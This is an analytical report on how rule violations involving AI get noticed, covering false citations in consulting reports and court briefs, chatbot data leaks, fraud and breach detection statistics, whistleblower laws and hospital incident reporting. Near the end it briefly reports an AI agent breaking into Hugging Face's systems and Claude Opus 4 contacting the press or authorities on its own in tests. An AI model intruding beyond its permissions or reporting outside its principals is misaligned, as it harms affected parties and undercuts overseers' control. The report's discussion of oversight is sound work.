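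Most of the remaining faults took more patience than expertise to find. After the story broke, DEWR compiled a table of the references and marked each as accurate or in need of review. The problems ranged from trivial ones, such as a misspelled name, to citations of sections of an act that do not exist. The total was 59 potentially inaccurate references, according to the Australian Financial Review's *Deloitte's AI-tainted Employment Department Report Was Worse Than First Thought* (2025). DEWR caught the wrong number on a 2017 ombudsman's report in two footnotes but passed the same wrong number in two others.

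### Deloitte in Newfoundland and Labrador

Three months later, The Independent, a small Canadian news outlet, found similar faults in another Deloitte report. The government of Newfoundland and Labrador had paid nearly C$1.6 million for the report, a ten-year health workforce plan that it released on May 29, 2025. In late November, the outlet reported in *Major N.L. healthcare report contains errors likely generated by A.I* that at least four citations in the 526-page plan were to papers that did not exist or that nobody could find.

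The reporter, Justin Brake, had reason to check the citations, because Radio-Canada had exposed false ones in the province's education plan in September, according to CTV News, and the Australian affair had made international news in October. He contacted people Deloitte had named as authors. Martha MacLeod, a retired professor of nursing, said her team had never done the cost-effectiveness analysis attributed to it and never had the financial data for one. Gail Tomblin Murphy, a nursing researcher, said the paper attributed to her did not exist and she had worked with only three of its six other named authors.

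It would have been hard to spot the false citations by looking for implausible claims. One was attached to the statement that respiratory therapists in acute care had found the pandemic stressful, which few readers would think to question. Its link led to a real page on the right journal's website, so it would also have passed a broken-link test like DEWR's. Someone had to open the page to see that it was about something else.

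The false citations had been in the report for almost six months. The province asked Deloitte to review the report (The Independent, *Provincial government responds to Deloitte report found to contain false citations*), and Deloitte stood by its conclusions. It told Fortune (2025) that AI had not written the report but had been "selectively used to support a small number of research citations". In August 2026, the province's accounting regulator said it could not investigate the legal entity that produced the report (Brake, 2026).

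In both countries, the overseer relied on the firm that had made the errors to find the rest of them. This saves the overseer work, and the firm knows best what its staff did. But in Australia the firm's first answer was wrong about where the errors were and did not mention AI.

### KPMG and PwC

Faulty reports embarrassed two more large consulting firms, KPMG and PwC, in 2026. The firms had published the reports to advertise their expertise, so there was no client to check them. GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI text and false citations, found the faults.

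In October 2025, KPMG published a report on how companies around the world use AI agents. GPTZero found it through an automated search for reports with suspect citations, according to GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations*. The AI Incident Database's *KPMG Report Allegedly Included Hallucinated Citations and Inaccurate Agentic AI Case Studies* (2026) dates the publication of GPTZero's findings to June 2026, about seven and a half months after the report appeared. GPTZero judged only five of the 45 citations accurate. Another 28 loosely matched a real source but had a wrong title, author or date, and 12 were too vague to trace.

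GPTZero counts a paraphrased title as a fault, and some of the faults it found are minor, so "five out of 45" makes the report sound more invented than it is. GPTZero also judged whether each source supports KPMG's claim, and those results are more damaging. Of the 33 sources it could assess, 12 supported the claim, 7 partly supported it and 14 did not. One claim about AI agents on Japanese trains cited a press release from 2019, years before such agents were on sale.

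Only one of the five accurate citations fully supported its claim, while eleven of the inaccurate ones did. A clerk who checked only whether each citation was accurate would have passed four that did not fully support KPMG's claims and queried eleven that did.

People with direct knowledge then confirmed the main point. According to The Next Web's *KPMG pulled its AI report*, the bank UBS, Transport for London, the Swiss railways and Britain's National Health Service told the *Financial Times* that KPMG had described their use of AI wrongly. They could recognize the errors without any skill in detecting AI text, because KPMG was writing about them.

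GPTZero next examined four reports by PwC's Middle East firm and flagged suspected AI content and false citations. The oldest report, from October 2024, had been public for about 21 months when OECD's *PwC Middle East Reports Found Riddled with AI-Generated Misinformation* (2026) recorded the case in July 2026. The *Financial Times* verified the findings first, according to eWeek's *GPTZero Flags Suspected AI Content and False Citations in PwC Reports*.

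Only four citations in the PwC reports met GPTZero's definition of an AI fabrication. GPTZero made a more serious charge in a later installment of its *Chasing the Hallucinations*, about PwC's claim that public bodies in Denmark, Saudi Arabia, the United States and Australia were using a PwC product called Citizen Pulse. The footnotes led mostly to the home pages of government websites, and none of the pages mentioned the product. The missing mentions are weaker evidence than the denials in the KPMG case, because a government could use a product without announcing it. GPTZero also found signs of an Australian survey with the same name.

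One PwC footnote contained a more direct trace of AI use, a web address ending in a tag that ChatGPT adds to links. Somebody had probably copied the link from a chatbot. The tag doesn't show that a chatbot wrote any of the text, or that PwC's rules forbade using one.

### False citations in court

Lawsuits, unlike consulting reports, involve a second set of professionals with a motive to find mistakes. In the New York case *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), an injured passenger's lawyers filed a brief that relied on several nonexistent decisions. Two weeks later, before the judge had ruled on the brief, the airline's lawyers told the court that they could not find most of the decisions. The judge ordered the passenger's lawyers to produce them, and they submitted texts that ChatGPT had made up.

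An opponent doesn't always catch a false citation before a judge relies on it. In *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), a divorce case in Georgia, the trial judge signed an order that relied on two nonexistent decisions. The husband's lawyer had apparently drafted the order. The wife pointed out the false citations on appeal, and the Georgia Court of Appeals vacated the order. By then the husband's lawyer had filed a brief with eleven more citations that were invented or irrelevant.

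The Georgia judge was qualified to recognize the problem and could have looked up both decisions in minutes. Expert reviewers in other fields have missed similar faults. Sharon Goldman (2026) reports in *NeurIPS, one of the world's top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers* that GPTZero found more than a hundred false citations in papers accepted by the conference, whose reviewers are AI researchers. Expertise helps only if the expert knows the cited work or checks it.

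### Leaks, and one intrusion

The automated warnings in the summer of 2025 about the leak at CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, led to an internal review by its parent department, the Department of Homeland Security. The public learned of the acting director's uploads to ChatGPT only on January 27, 2026, when Politico published an account from four department officials, according to TechRepublic's *Trump's Acting Cyber Chief Allegedly Leaked Data to ChatGPT*. Grassley, whose Senate committee post involves overseeing the executive branch, cited that article in a letter to the acting director nine days later.

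Software alerted the department that documents had left the network, even though the person responsible ran the agency. Congress, the other overseer, had no access to the alerts and depended on officials willing to talk to a reporter.

The solicitor's uploads in the British immigration cases triggered no warning, and the clients had no way of noticing them. The uploads came to light because the solicitor admitted to them during the tribunal's inquiry into false citations. The false citations were a visible violation that gave the tribunal a reason to ask questions, and its questions uncovered a breach of a different rule that had left no trace in the filed documents.

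The party affected by an AI agent's violation can also be the first to notice it. In July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, caught an intrusion by an AI agent and disclosed it five days before OpenAI announced that its models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

### Who noticed, and what they knew

| Case | Who noticed | What they knew | How long it stood | What the overseer had done |
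|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte, Australia | An academic in the field | The supposed author's work | 7 weeks | Tested footnote links in the draft |
| Deloitte, Newfoundland and Labrador | A local reporter, then the named authors | What the authors had really written | Almost 6 months | Accepted and published the plan |
| KPMG | A detection company, then organizations in the report | How those organizations used AI | About 7½ months | No outside client; KPMG published it |
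| PwC Middle East | A detection company | Where the footnotes led | Up to 21 months | No outside client; PwC published it |
| *Mata v. Avianca* | Opposing lawyers | That they could not find the decisions | 2 weeks | Had not yet ruled on the brief |
| *Shahid v. Esaam* | The losing party, on appeal | That the decisions did not exist | Until the appeal | Signed an order relying on them |
| CISA | Automated alerts | What had left the network | Alerts in summer 2025; public about 6 months later | Installed monitoring |
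| British solicitor | The solicitor | What they had uploaded | Until the solicitor admitted it | Asked about false citations |

The official overseer did not find the fault by reading the work in any of these cases. Most of the people who found one were not better judges of the work as a whole. Rudge knew one professor's books, MacLeod knew what her own team had studied, and Transport for London knew what it did with AI. Each could settle one narrow factual question with almost no effort, and the answer was enough to discredit a long document.

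An overseer can look for such people. DEWR could have emailed ten of the living authors cited in the Deloitte report and asked whether they had written the cited works. In *Deloitte's Citation Situation & GPTZero's Citation Solution*, Shmatko, Esau and Cui count 19 invented citations among the 141 in the Australian report, so a random sample of ten would have had about a 78 percent chance of including at least one. The chance would be much lower for a report with a single false citation, and the method depends on authors answering their email. It also tests only whether the work exists, unless the overseer sends the authors the relevant passage and asks if their work supports it. Boughey's answer to that question was the most informative comment on Deloitte's corrections.

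The opposing lawyers in New York were much quicker than anyone in the consulting cases. They had to answer the brief, they would gain from discrediting it, and they knew where to complain. Rudge had no duty to read the Deloitte report, and KPMG's readers included trade publications that repeated its claims. Eight cases are too few to establish that opponents are generally faster, but McCubbins and Schwartz's account of fire alarms would predict this pattern.

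Word of a problem often reached the overseer indirectly. In both Deloitte cases, the government heard about the problem when a journalist asked for comment. Publicity may have made Deloitte respond within hours. But whether the government found out depended on an editor thinking the story worth running, and an editor might have rejected a story about a smaller firm or a cheaper report.

One discovery also tends to lead to others. The nonexistent book led Rudge to the invented quotation and DEWR to the reference list. GPTZero went on to examine the four largest accounting and consulting firms. The first false citation is useful to an overseer mainly as a reason to search the rest of the document, and perhaps the supplier's other work.

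### What case reports cannot show

Somebody caught every case in this section, and an editor, a court or a company then chose to publicize it. Suppose consultants produce 100 reports with invented sources and another 100 in which AI has misread genuine ones. If outsiders expose ten percent of the reports with invented sources and one percent of those with misreadings, the press will report ten cases of invented sources and one misreading, although the two faults are equally common. The cases therefore can't show which violations are more common or what share of them get caught.

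Fake references probably dominate the published cases because a reader can check one in a few minutes and the result is hard to dispute. When the journalist pointed out that Deloitte had cited an article by the welfare scholar Terry Carney that contradicted its argument, Deloitte called the conflict "largely academic" and defended its reading, but it could not defend citing a book that did not exist. The published cases include no violations that left the work correct, such as citations that nobody checked but that happened to be genuine.

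The four consulting cases also involve documents that anyone could download. Neither Rudge nor GPTZero's search could have found a false citation in a confidential memo. A client who pays for private advice has fewer people who might warn it than DEWR had, and possibly none. The leak cases are just as unrepresentative. One involved a senior official at an agency that specializes in computer security, and the other involved a solicitor who was already answering a tribunal's questions.

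The durations in the table are probably shorter than such faults usually last. The table includes only faults that someone noticed, so it omits any false citation that has stood unnoticed since 2024. The durations also depend on when someone started looking. For example, PwC's oldest report was no harder to check in 2024 than in 2026.

GPTZero's claims call for some caution because its investigations also advertise its product. Both the KPMG and the PwC articles end by inviting readers to try it. GPTZero says the investigations have "proven the accuracy" of its tools, but a list of successes can't establish a detection rate or a false-positive rate. It acknowledges that its citation checker wrongly flags more citations than it misses, because it flags anything it can't verify online. The totals also depend on what is counted. GPTZero found more than 30 faulty citations in the Australian report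 and classed 19 of them as AI fabrications, while the later review reported by the *Australian Financial Review* counted 59 potentially inaccurate references.

None of this makes GPTZero's main findings false. Anyone can check PwC's footnotes, and the organizations that disowned KPMG's claims had nothing to gain from GPTZero's sales. The evidence that AI caused the errors is weaker. Deloitte admitted it in Australia and conceded a limited role for AI in Canada. For KPMG, the AI Incident Database lists the extent of AI's involvement as unconfirmed. GPTZero infers that AI was involved from the type of error and its own AI detector, but a careless person can also get a title wrong.

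## Fraud and breach records: tips and whistleblowing

Investigators keep records of thousands of violations that newspapers never reported. The largest collections cover fraud and data breaches rather than the misuse of AI, but they show who noticed a violation when the person in charge did not. In the fraud cases, the violation most often came to light through a tip.

### Who finds workplace fraud

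The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators, regularly collects cases that its members have investigated. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories. In each, someone deliberately misused an employer's money or property for personal gain.

Tips first exposed 43 percent of the frauds. Internal auditors found 15 percent, and managers reviewing the work found 13 percent. About 5 percent were discovered by accident, and external auditors found at most 3 percent. Tips have been the most common means of detection in every edition since 1996.

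Employees supplied 55 percent of the tips, customers 21 percent and vendors 11 percent. Another 14 percent were anonymous. Employee tips therefore started about 24 percent of all cases, far more than internal auditors did, even though looking for fraud is part of an auditor's job.

Tips often came late. The median fraud exposed by a tip had already lasted 12 months, compared with 6 months for frauds found by surveillance or monitoring and 24 months for those the police reported to the employer. ACFE concludes that organizations that search actively find fraud sooner. That is plausible, but the comparison overstates the benefit if the police mostly report frauds that every other check has missed.

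Organizations with a hotline or other formal reporting system had a median loss of $100,000 and caught the fraud after 11 months, compared with $150,000 and 17 months for those without one. Organizations that set up hotlines probably have better controls in general, so the hotline may not explain the whole difference.

### Who exposed large corporate frauds

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied much bigger frauds, often committed by the people running the company. They started from lawsuits by shareholders, because US law firms sue after almost any bad news that lowers a share price, and a serious fraud rarely becomes public without such a suit. Of 2,171 suits filed from 1996 to 2004, they kept those against US companies with at least $750 million in assets. They then dropped weak cases, including those that courts dismissed or that settled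 for less than $3 million. This left 216 alleged frauds. (Companies almost never admit wrongdoing when they settle.)

For each case, Dyck and colleagues read around 800 news articles to identify who first forced the matter into the open. This was not always the person the press called the whistleblower. Sherron Watkins is famous as the Enron whistleblower, but the researchers credit the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal*.

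In 64 cases the company's own management or board brought out the fraud. Various others exposed the remaining 152:

| Who exposed the fraud | Share of the 152 cases |
|---|---|
| Employees | 17% |
| Short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) | 14.5% |
| Financial analysts | about 14% |
| Journalists | 13% |
| Industry regulators, such as those for energy or medicines | 13% |
| Auditors | 10.5% |
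| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | 7% |
| Law firms | 3% |
| Shareholders | 3% |

Auditors and the SEC, which the law charges with policing company accounts, together exposed less than a fifth of the cases. Reporters gain little by exposing small irregularities at obscure companies, and when the researchers weighted each case by the resulting fines and settlements, the journalists' share rose to 24 percent and the auditors' fell to 7 percent.

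Access to information explains part of the pattern. Employees and industry regulators come across evidence of fraud while doing something else, such as enforcing a safety standard, whereas a short seller has to search financial reports for it. In the researchers' statistical model, groups with inside information were 15 percentage points more likely to expose a fraud. The difference disappeared once they weighted cases by size, presumably because a huge fraud gives outsiders enough reason to investigate. Most violations of AI rules, such as a pasted spreadsheet or an unread citation, are small by comparison, so they resemble the cases where inside access mattered.

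Auditors had good access to information but poor incentives to expose fraud. Half of those who exposed a client's fraud lost the client around the same time, compared with about 15 percent of auditors whose client's fraud came out some other way. Auditors' share of exposures rose from 6 to 24 percent after the Enron and WorldCom scandals, when a new standard gave them more responsibility for detecting fraud. The standard probably helped, but the recent collapse of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, may also have contributed.

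### Who notices a data breach

The best-known figures on data breaches come from companies that sell security products and advice, and these companies benefit when breaches look alarming. The figures describe the companies' clients or organizations that agreed to take part in a study.

| Vendor data | Victim's own staff or tools | Outsider | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandiant, investigations in 2025 | 52% | 34% | 14% |
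| Mandiant, ransomware cases only | 41% | 15% | 44% |
| IBM, 2025 edition | 50% | 31% | 19% |
| IBM, breaches involving unapproved AI tools | 57% | 31% | 12% |

In both sets of figures, about half the victims learned of the breach from somebody else. The share of breaches found internally has risen. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) puts it at 43 percent a year earlier, and IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025) gives 33 percent for 2023 and 42 percent for 2024.

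How often a breach comes to light through the attacker depends on what the attacker wants. Ransomware gangs have to announce themselves because they lock a victim's files and demand payment, while spies try to stay hidden. In Mandiant's data, the median intruder spent 14 days in a network before anyone noticed, but the median for espionage cases was 122 days. Intrusions using one especially stealthy program lasted 393 days on average. Organizations commonly delete their logs after 90 days, so the record of how an intruder got in may be gone by the time someone looks for it. An employer that first hears of a chatbot upload a year later could also find that the record is gone.

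IBM reports that security teams took an average of 172 days to identify the breaches they found, while Mandiant reports a median of 14 days. A few very long cases can raise an average much more than a median, and the two samples also differ. Neither figure is a reliable guide to how fast an ordinary company would notice a breach.

Security firms call the use of AI tools without an employer's approval "shadow AI". It can contribute to a breach by putting company data somewhere with weaker protection. The 57 percent in the table covers only breaches that somebody found, so it may make employers look better at finding such breaches themselves than they are. In the same study, 11 percent of organizations didn't know whether they had had a shadow-AI incident.

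The following year's edition studied 602 breached organizations, according to IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026). The share with shadow-AI incidents rose from 20 to 43 percent, and nearly half of the incidents involved lost or compromised data, according to Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026). Since every organization in the study had suffered a breach, the 43 percent figure can't be taken as an estimate for companies in general. Part of the increase may come from employers starting to look for shadow AI.

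Verizon's *2026 DBIR* (2026) includes records from software that inspects data as it leaves company devices. Sending data to unapproved AI tools ranks third among the non-malicious insider actions that the software caught, and its share quadrupled in a year. Source code was the most common material sent, while research and technical documents appeared in 3.2 percent of the policy violations. The report also finds that 67 percent of people using AI on company devices did so through non-company accounts.

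Verizon's press release for the report, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), misstates one of these figures. It says that employee use of unapproved AI tripled to 45 percent, but in the report, 45 percent is the share of employees who regularly use any AI on company devices, "authorized or not".

Outsiders notice an ordinary breach when, for example, stolen records turn up for sale. Text that an employee pastes into a chatbot usually doesn't resurface, and no attacker announces it. Detection then depends on the employer's own monitoring, a colleague who saw it happen, or a confession. The two uploads described earlier, at CISA and at the British law firm, came to light through monitoring and a confession.

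### Why a share of catches can mislead

A detection rate can't be calculated from any of these records, because they leave out the violations that nobody found. Tips exposed 43 percent of the frauds in ACFE's report, but probably a much smaller share of all fraud, since later research suggests that most corporate fraud is never caught.

The share of violations caught through each channel can also mislead an overseer about which channel to improve. Suppose a company's staff commit 1,000 violations in a year: 200 padded expense claims, which colleagues often notice, and 800 uploads of confidential files to chatbots, which they don't. Colleagues report 80 of the expense claims, and monitoring software catches 40 of the uploads. The company's records then contain 120 violations, two-thirds of them caught through tips. If a manager concluded that tips work best and spent the budget on a better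 hotline, 95 percent of the uploads would still go unnoticed.

Records usually credit whichever source detected the violation first. If a colleague reports a fraud in its twelfth month, the record lists a tip, even if an auditor would have found it two months later. If the company then installs software that catches the same kind of fraud by its sixth month, the share of cases credited to tips will fall, even though employees are as willing to report as before.

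Dyck and colleagues drew their sample of frauds from shareholder lawsuits, so it also leaves out misconduct that a board discovers early and stops quietly. Their figures therefore can't show how well internal controls work, only who exposes fraud after those controls have failed.

### What insiders know

An overseer usually sees finished work, after the person who broke the rule has had time to hide the evidence. Only 11 percent of ACFE's cases involved no attempt at concealment. Fraudsters created false paper documents in 39 percent of cases and false electronic ones in 28 percent. A forged invoice is designed to satisfy the person who checks invoices, but it will not fool a warehouse worker who knows the goods never arrived, and that worker can report this without any training in accounting.

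An AI violation can be just as obvious to a colleague, who may know that the analyst produced a report with sixty sources in one afternoon, or may have seen the client's spreadsheet open beside a chatbot. The manager who receives the report can see neither. The colleague knows one decisive fact, as Christopher Rudge did when he recognized the nonexistent book in the Deloitte report. Unlike the published report Rudge could work from, the colleague's evidence may not appear in any document.

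How much colleagues see depends on the violation. They may well know who relies on AI in breach of a client's contract. They are less likely to know whether someone checked the output, because reading a source looks much the same as merely opening it. They don't see someone upload a file from home.

Colleagues may also see the violation and not consider it wrong. Someone who uses a personal chatbot account every day is unlikely to report a coworker for doing the same, and reporting may expose their own conduct. Most theft differs because honest coworkers recognize it as wrong.

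### Why many of them keep quiet

Whistleblowers' careers often suffer when they speak up. Of the employees in Dyck and colleagues' study whose names became public, 82 percent said they had lost their jobs, quit under pressure or had their responsibilities significantly changed. The lawyer for James Bingham, who exposed misconduct at Xerox, said Bingham would "never get a job in Corporate America again". More than a third of the employee whistleblowers in the study concealed their identity.

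The sample includes only 27 employee whistleblowers, and the 82 percent figure relies on their own accounts. Even so, the study probably understates the harm employees risk by speaking up. It includes only people who decided that speaking up was worth it, and those who expected the worst treatment had the most reason to stay silent. The researchers also found no effect from the protections Congress gave employees after Enron in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002.

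Reporting a superior is harder still. In ACFE's cases, frauds lasted a median of 8 months when committed by ordinary employees and 23 months when committed by owners or executives. Executives can override controls, which would explain some of the difference even if their staff weren't afraid to report them. But people who reported a fraud outside formal channels most often told their direct supervisor, which doesn't help if the supervisor committed the fraud or is friends with the person who did.

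Confidentiality agreements can stop people from reporting violations. An SEC rule forbids companies to use them to keep anyone from reporting possible securities violations to the agency. The problem extends to clients as well as employees. In 2024 J.P. Morgan Securities agreed to pay $18 million over agreements that discouraged some of its clients from volunteering information to the SEC. The same year, OpenAI drew criticism for exit agreements under which departing staff could lose equity they had already earned if they disparaged the company. OpenAI apologized and said it would not enforce those terms.

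Many whistleblower laws protect someone who reports what they reasonably believe to be a breach of the law. In a June 2024 open letter, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind argued that this was too narrow for their industry, because many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. At an ordinary company, an employee may not know whether a colleague's upload broke a rule, because that can depend on a client's contract they have never read or on permission they don't know the colleague has. The dispute over the CISA director's uploads centered on such a permission.

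An overseer can easily remove some of this doubt by naming the approved tools and the files that may not go into them, so that a junior employee can recognize a violation. Staff who are told only to "use AI responsibly" have to guess what counts as a violation, and people are unlikely to risk their careers by reporting a guess.

### What rewards can do

The clearest evidence that money affects whether people report fraud comes from American healthcare. Under the False Claims Act, a person who exposes fraud against the US government can receive 15 to 30 percent of what the government recovers. Public programs pay for much of the country's healthcare, so healthcare fraud often qualifies. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41 percent of the healthcare frauds in their sample and 14 percent of those in other industries.

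Healthcare differs from other industries in more than its whistleblower rewards, and the researchers tested some other explanations. Employees might care more about wrongdoing in sensitive, regulated industries, but regulation did not explain the difference. Healthcare companies might have fewer layers of management, so that ordinary staff see more of what executives do. That had some effect, but the healthcare result remained after accounting for it. The rewards also did not seem to attract weak accusations, since frivolous lawsuits made up a smaller share of the total in healthcare than elsewhere. The comparison still depends on a few dozen frauds at most, and the rewards were not assigned at random.

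In the three settled reward cases in the sample, whistleblowers received $35 million, $35 million and $70 million, though they waited five to ten years. Ted Beatty, a former trainee at the energy company Dynegy, had no law entitling him to a reward. He tried to bet against the company's shares but stopped when he realized this would break insider-trading rules. He gave information to a short seller, who did not pay him, and to lawyers, who gave him a small consulting contract. A newspaper refused to pay him, and the government would not hire him as a consultant.

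Some arithmetic shows why rewards suit large frauds. Suppose an employee thinks that reporting carries an 80 percent chance of losing a job, at a cost of $200,000. The expected loss is $160,000. If the whistleblower would receive 20 percent of any money recovered, and there is a 10 percent chance of recovering it, the report pays only if

0.2 × 0.1 × recovery > $160,000

so the recovery must exceed $8 million. People also report out of conscience or anger, or to protect themselves from prosecution, and anonymity reduces the expected loss. But few AI violations in an office would involve anything like $8 million. If an analyst pastes a client's figures into a chatbot, there may be no money to recover at all.

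An employer could instead pay a modest fixed bonus for a confirmed report. That might be enough where the main deterrent is brief awkwardness at work. The bonus also gives colleagues a reason to watch one another, and perhaps to let a small violation grow until it is worth reporting.

### How many tips prove useful

ACFE's report includes only cases that investigators treated as fraud, so it can't show how often tips are wrong. Measuring that requires the records of an office that receives tips. The SEC runs one of the largest reward programs, paying 10 to 30 percent of the money collected when a tip leads to penalties of more than $1 million. By September 2024, it had awarded over $2.2 billion to 444 people.

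In the year to that date, the SEC received nearly 25,000 tips and made awards to 47 people. Two people together sent more than 14,000 of the tips. Excluding those, there were roughly 230 tips for every award. This ratio doesn't measure the share of tips that were accurate, because the awards mostly relate to tips from earlier years, and a tip can be accurate and useful without leading to a million-dollar penalty. But SEC staff still have to sort through every tip, and the two senders show how easily a few people can flood a channel that is open to everyone. Chatbots have since made it much easier to write a long, plausible complaint.

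Reports to an employer's own hotline concern more everyday matters. The accounting researchers Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch studied more than a million such reports at US public companies, using records from the hotline provider NAVEX. Companies that received more reports later faced fewer lawsuits and paid less in settlements, probably because managers heard about problems while they could still fix them. Employees may also report more at well-run companies because they trust the company, in which case the number of reports is partly a sign of good management.

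A large number of hotline reports is not evidence that a workforce behaves badly. If reports of AI misuse double after a training session, staff may have learned what to report. A manager can learn very little from an absence of reports, because staff may be following the rules or may be too afraid to report violations.

### Protection for staff at AI companies

Lawmakers have begun to write whistleblower rules for the companies that build advanced AI. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids developers of the most powerful models from retaliating against certain employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe the report. A catastrophic danger must be a specific and substantial threat to public health or safety, from a risk that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion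 in damage.

This partly addresses the complaint in the 2024 open letter, since an employee may report a sufficiently grave danger without identifying a law that the company has broken. But the protection covers only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. The act protects them if they report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or suitable people inside the company, but not if they go to a newspaper. An engineer in another department who discovers the same danger must rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of suspected lawbreaking.

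SB 53 also requires the largest developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel and to give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the company's response. Without these updates, an insider can't tell whether the company is investigating the report or has buried it, and so doesn't know when to go to the attorney general. A separate part of the act requires developers to report serious safety incidents to the state.

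The EU's AI Office, which supervises the developers of general-purpose AI models, opened an online tool in November 2025 for reporting suspected breaches of the AI Act. People can report anonymously and stay anonymous while exchanging messages with officials afterwards. Under the Act, the EU's general rules against retaliation would not cover these reports until August 2, 2026, so anyone who used the tool in its first eight months had to rely mainly on anonymity for protection. That anonymity may not last long on a small safety team if only three people knew the reported fact.

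The United States has no equivalent federal law. Senator Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with support from both parties. It would cover reports of lawbreaking and of dangers to public safety and security, and would prevent companies from using employment agreements to waive the protection. As of December 2026, Congress has not passed the bill. If it doesn't do so before the session ends in early January, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

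There is little evidence yet about how insiders use the new channels. From 2027, California's attorney general must publish an anonymized annual summary of the reports received under SB 53. A low number in the first summary will be hard to interpret, as with any hotline, because people inside the companies may have seen nothing worth reporting or may not trust the channel.

These measures apply to companies that develop AI. They would not have helped a junior consultant who knew that nobody had checked the citations in Deloitte's Australian report, or a paralegal who watched a solicitor upload client documents. Such people depend on ordinary employment and whistleblower law, and on their employers' policies.

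### Violations without a witness

A tip reaches an overseer at the end of a chain. Let *w* be the share of violations that somebody witnesses, *r* the chance that the witness recognizes the violation, *s* the chance that they report it, and *a* the chance that the overseer then acts on the report correctly. The detection rate is roughly

*w* × *r* × *s* × *a*

Suppose half of all violations have a witness, witnesses recognize 40 percent of those and report 30 percent of what they recognize, and the overseer handles half the reports correctly. Tips then catch 3 percent of violations. A reward or a promise of anonymity that doubled people's willingness to report would raise this to 6 percent. Clearer rules would help witnesses recognize more violations, and better investigators would handle more reports correctly, but none of these measures would help with a violation that nobody saw.

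The overseer's lack of expertise matters again at the last step, checking the tip. Some tips take little expertise to check. If a colleague says that the analyst uploaded a particular file from an office laptop on Tuesday afternoon, someone in the IT department can look at Tuesday's logs. But if a safety researcher tells California's attorney general that a developer has underestimated how much its model could help someone build a weapon, the office will need its own experts to judge the claim, and the best-informed experts may work for the developer. Overseers can make more tips easy to check by requesting a file name, a date or a page number on the reporting form, although this may discourage a witness who has a well-founded worry but no document.

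Tips depend on someone witnessing the violation, and AI agents could make that less common. When five people prepare a report, each sees some of what the others do, and any of them can object. When one person gives the job to an agent, there may be nobody else who could notice that it sent a confidential file to an outside service or skipped a check, and that person may not notice either. Most of the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed rarely watched their agents work. If the share of violations with a witness fell from 50 to 5 percent, the detection rate in the example would fall from 3 to 0.3 percent, even with the same hotline and equally honest staff.

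Outsiders can still report it when an agent harms them, as Hugging Face did after an agent broke into its systems. But if an agent only leaks data or skips a check, anyone it harms may be unable to notice.

Another AI system could take the witness's place, since it can read every action that an agent records and has no career to lose. In 2025 Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude Opus 4 sometimes contacted the press or the authorities about apparent wrongdoing, in tests that gave it the means to do so and told it to act boldly. An overseer would have good reason to want such reports sent first to a person inside the organization, because a model may have only some of the relevant facts and may be reacting to false documents. It may also monitor so many agents that even a small false-positive rate produces more reports than anyone can investigate. An employee who reports a colleague can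 at least answer questions about what they saw, and usually has some idea of whether the colleague had permission.

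## Incident reporting systems and how much they capture

Often the only person who knows about a violation is the one who committed it. An incident reporting system is meant to get that person, or any witness, to report it to people who can prevent a repeat. In many incident reports, people describe their own mistakes, whereas tips are usually accusations. Hospitals and airlines have run such systems for decades, but AI companies have been legally required to report incidents only since 2025.

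### The path of a report

Suppose a hospital patient receives too much of a blood-thinning drug and starts to bleed. Before the hospital's safety office can learn of it, somebody must notice the bleeding, connect it with the drug, decide that it should be reported, and fill in a form. An analyst then categorizes the report and decides whether anyone should investigate. The event can be missed at any of these steps, and if nobody files the form, the office cannot tell which step failed.

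Hospitals are the best place to measure how much incident reporting misses because they keep detailed patient records. Independent reviewers can search a sample of those records for harm, and researchers can then calculate what share of the events they found also reached the hospital's reporting system. Reports alone can't provide that share because they don't include the events that went unreported.

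### What hospitals miss

Classen, Resar and colleagues (2011), in *'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events In Hospitals May Be Ten*, compared three ways of finding harm in the records of 795 patients from three large US hospitals that had invested heavily in safety. The first was each hospital's voluntary reporting system. The second was a set of automated indicators that search the codes hospitals assign at discharge. The third was the Global Trigger Tool, in which nurses and pharmacists look through the record for clues, such as an abnormal lab result or a dose of an antidote, and investigate each one. A physician then signs off on the result.

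The three methods found 393 harmful events. The trigger tool found 354, the automated indicators 35, and the voluntary reports 4. At one hospital, a physician-led team also reviewed the same patients' full records. The trigger tool had identified 95 percent of the patients the team found had been harmed, and the voluntary reports had identified none.

The institute that developed the trigger tool helped pay for the study, and all the researchers had ties to it. They also counted unpreventable harm, which staff may have seen no reason to report. The three counts add up to exactly 393, so either no two methods found the same event or the researchers credited each event to only one method. If they did the latter, the reporting systems may have caught more than four events. But the correction would have to be very large to make a capture rate of 1 percent look adequate.

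The best national figures come from *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), a report by the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services. For the report, physicians identified 302 harmful events in a random sample of 780 patients on Medicare, the public insurance program that mainly covers older Americans. Investigators then asked the hospitals whether their incident reporting systems had captured each event. Every hospital had such a system, but of the 293 events the hospitals answered for, the systems had captured 40, or 14 percent.

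Staff were no better at reporting the worst events. They reported only 2 of the 18 that killed or permanently disabled a patient. The unreported events included four deaths from bleeding after treatment with blood thinners.

HHS OIG also asked administrators why each missing event had gone unreported. They thought staff had not seen 62 percent of all the events as reportable. Another 25 percent were of a kind staff usually reported but had not reported this time. If staff had filed every report they would normally file, the system would still have captured only 38 percent of the harm. Persuading staff to speak up would not have captured the rest, because they didn't think there was anything to report.

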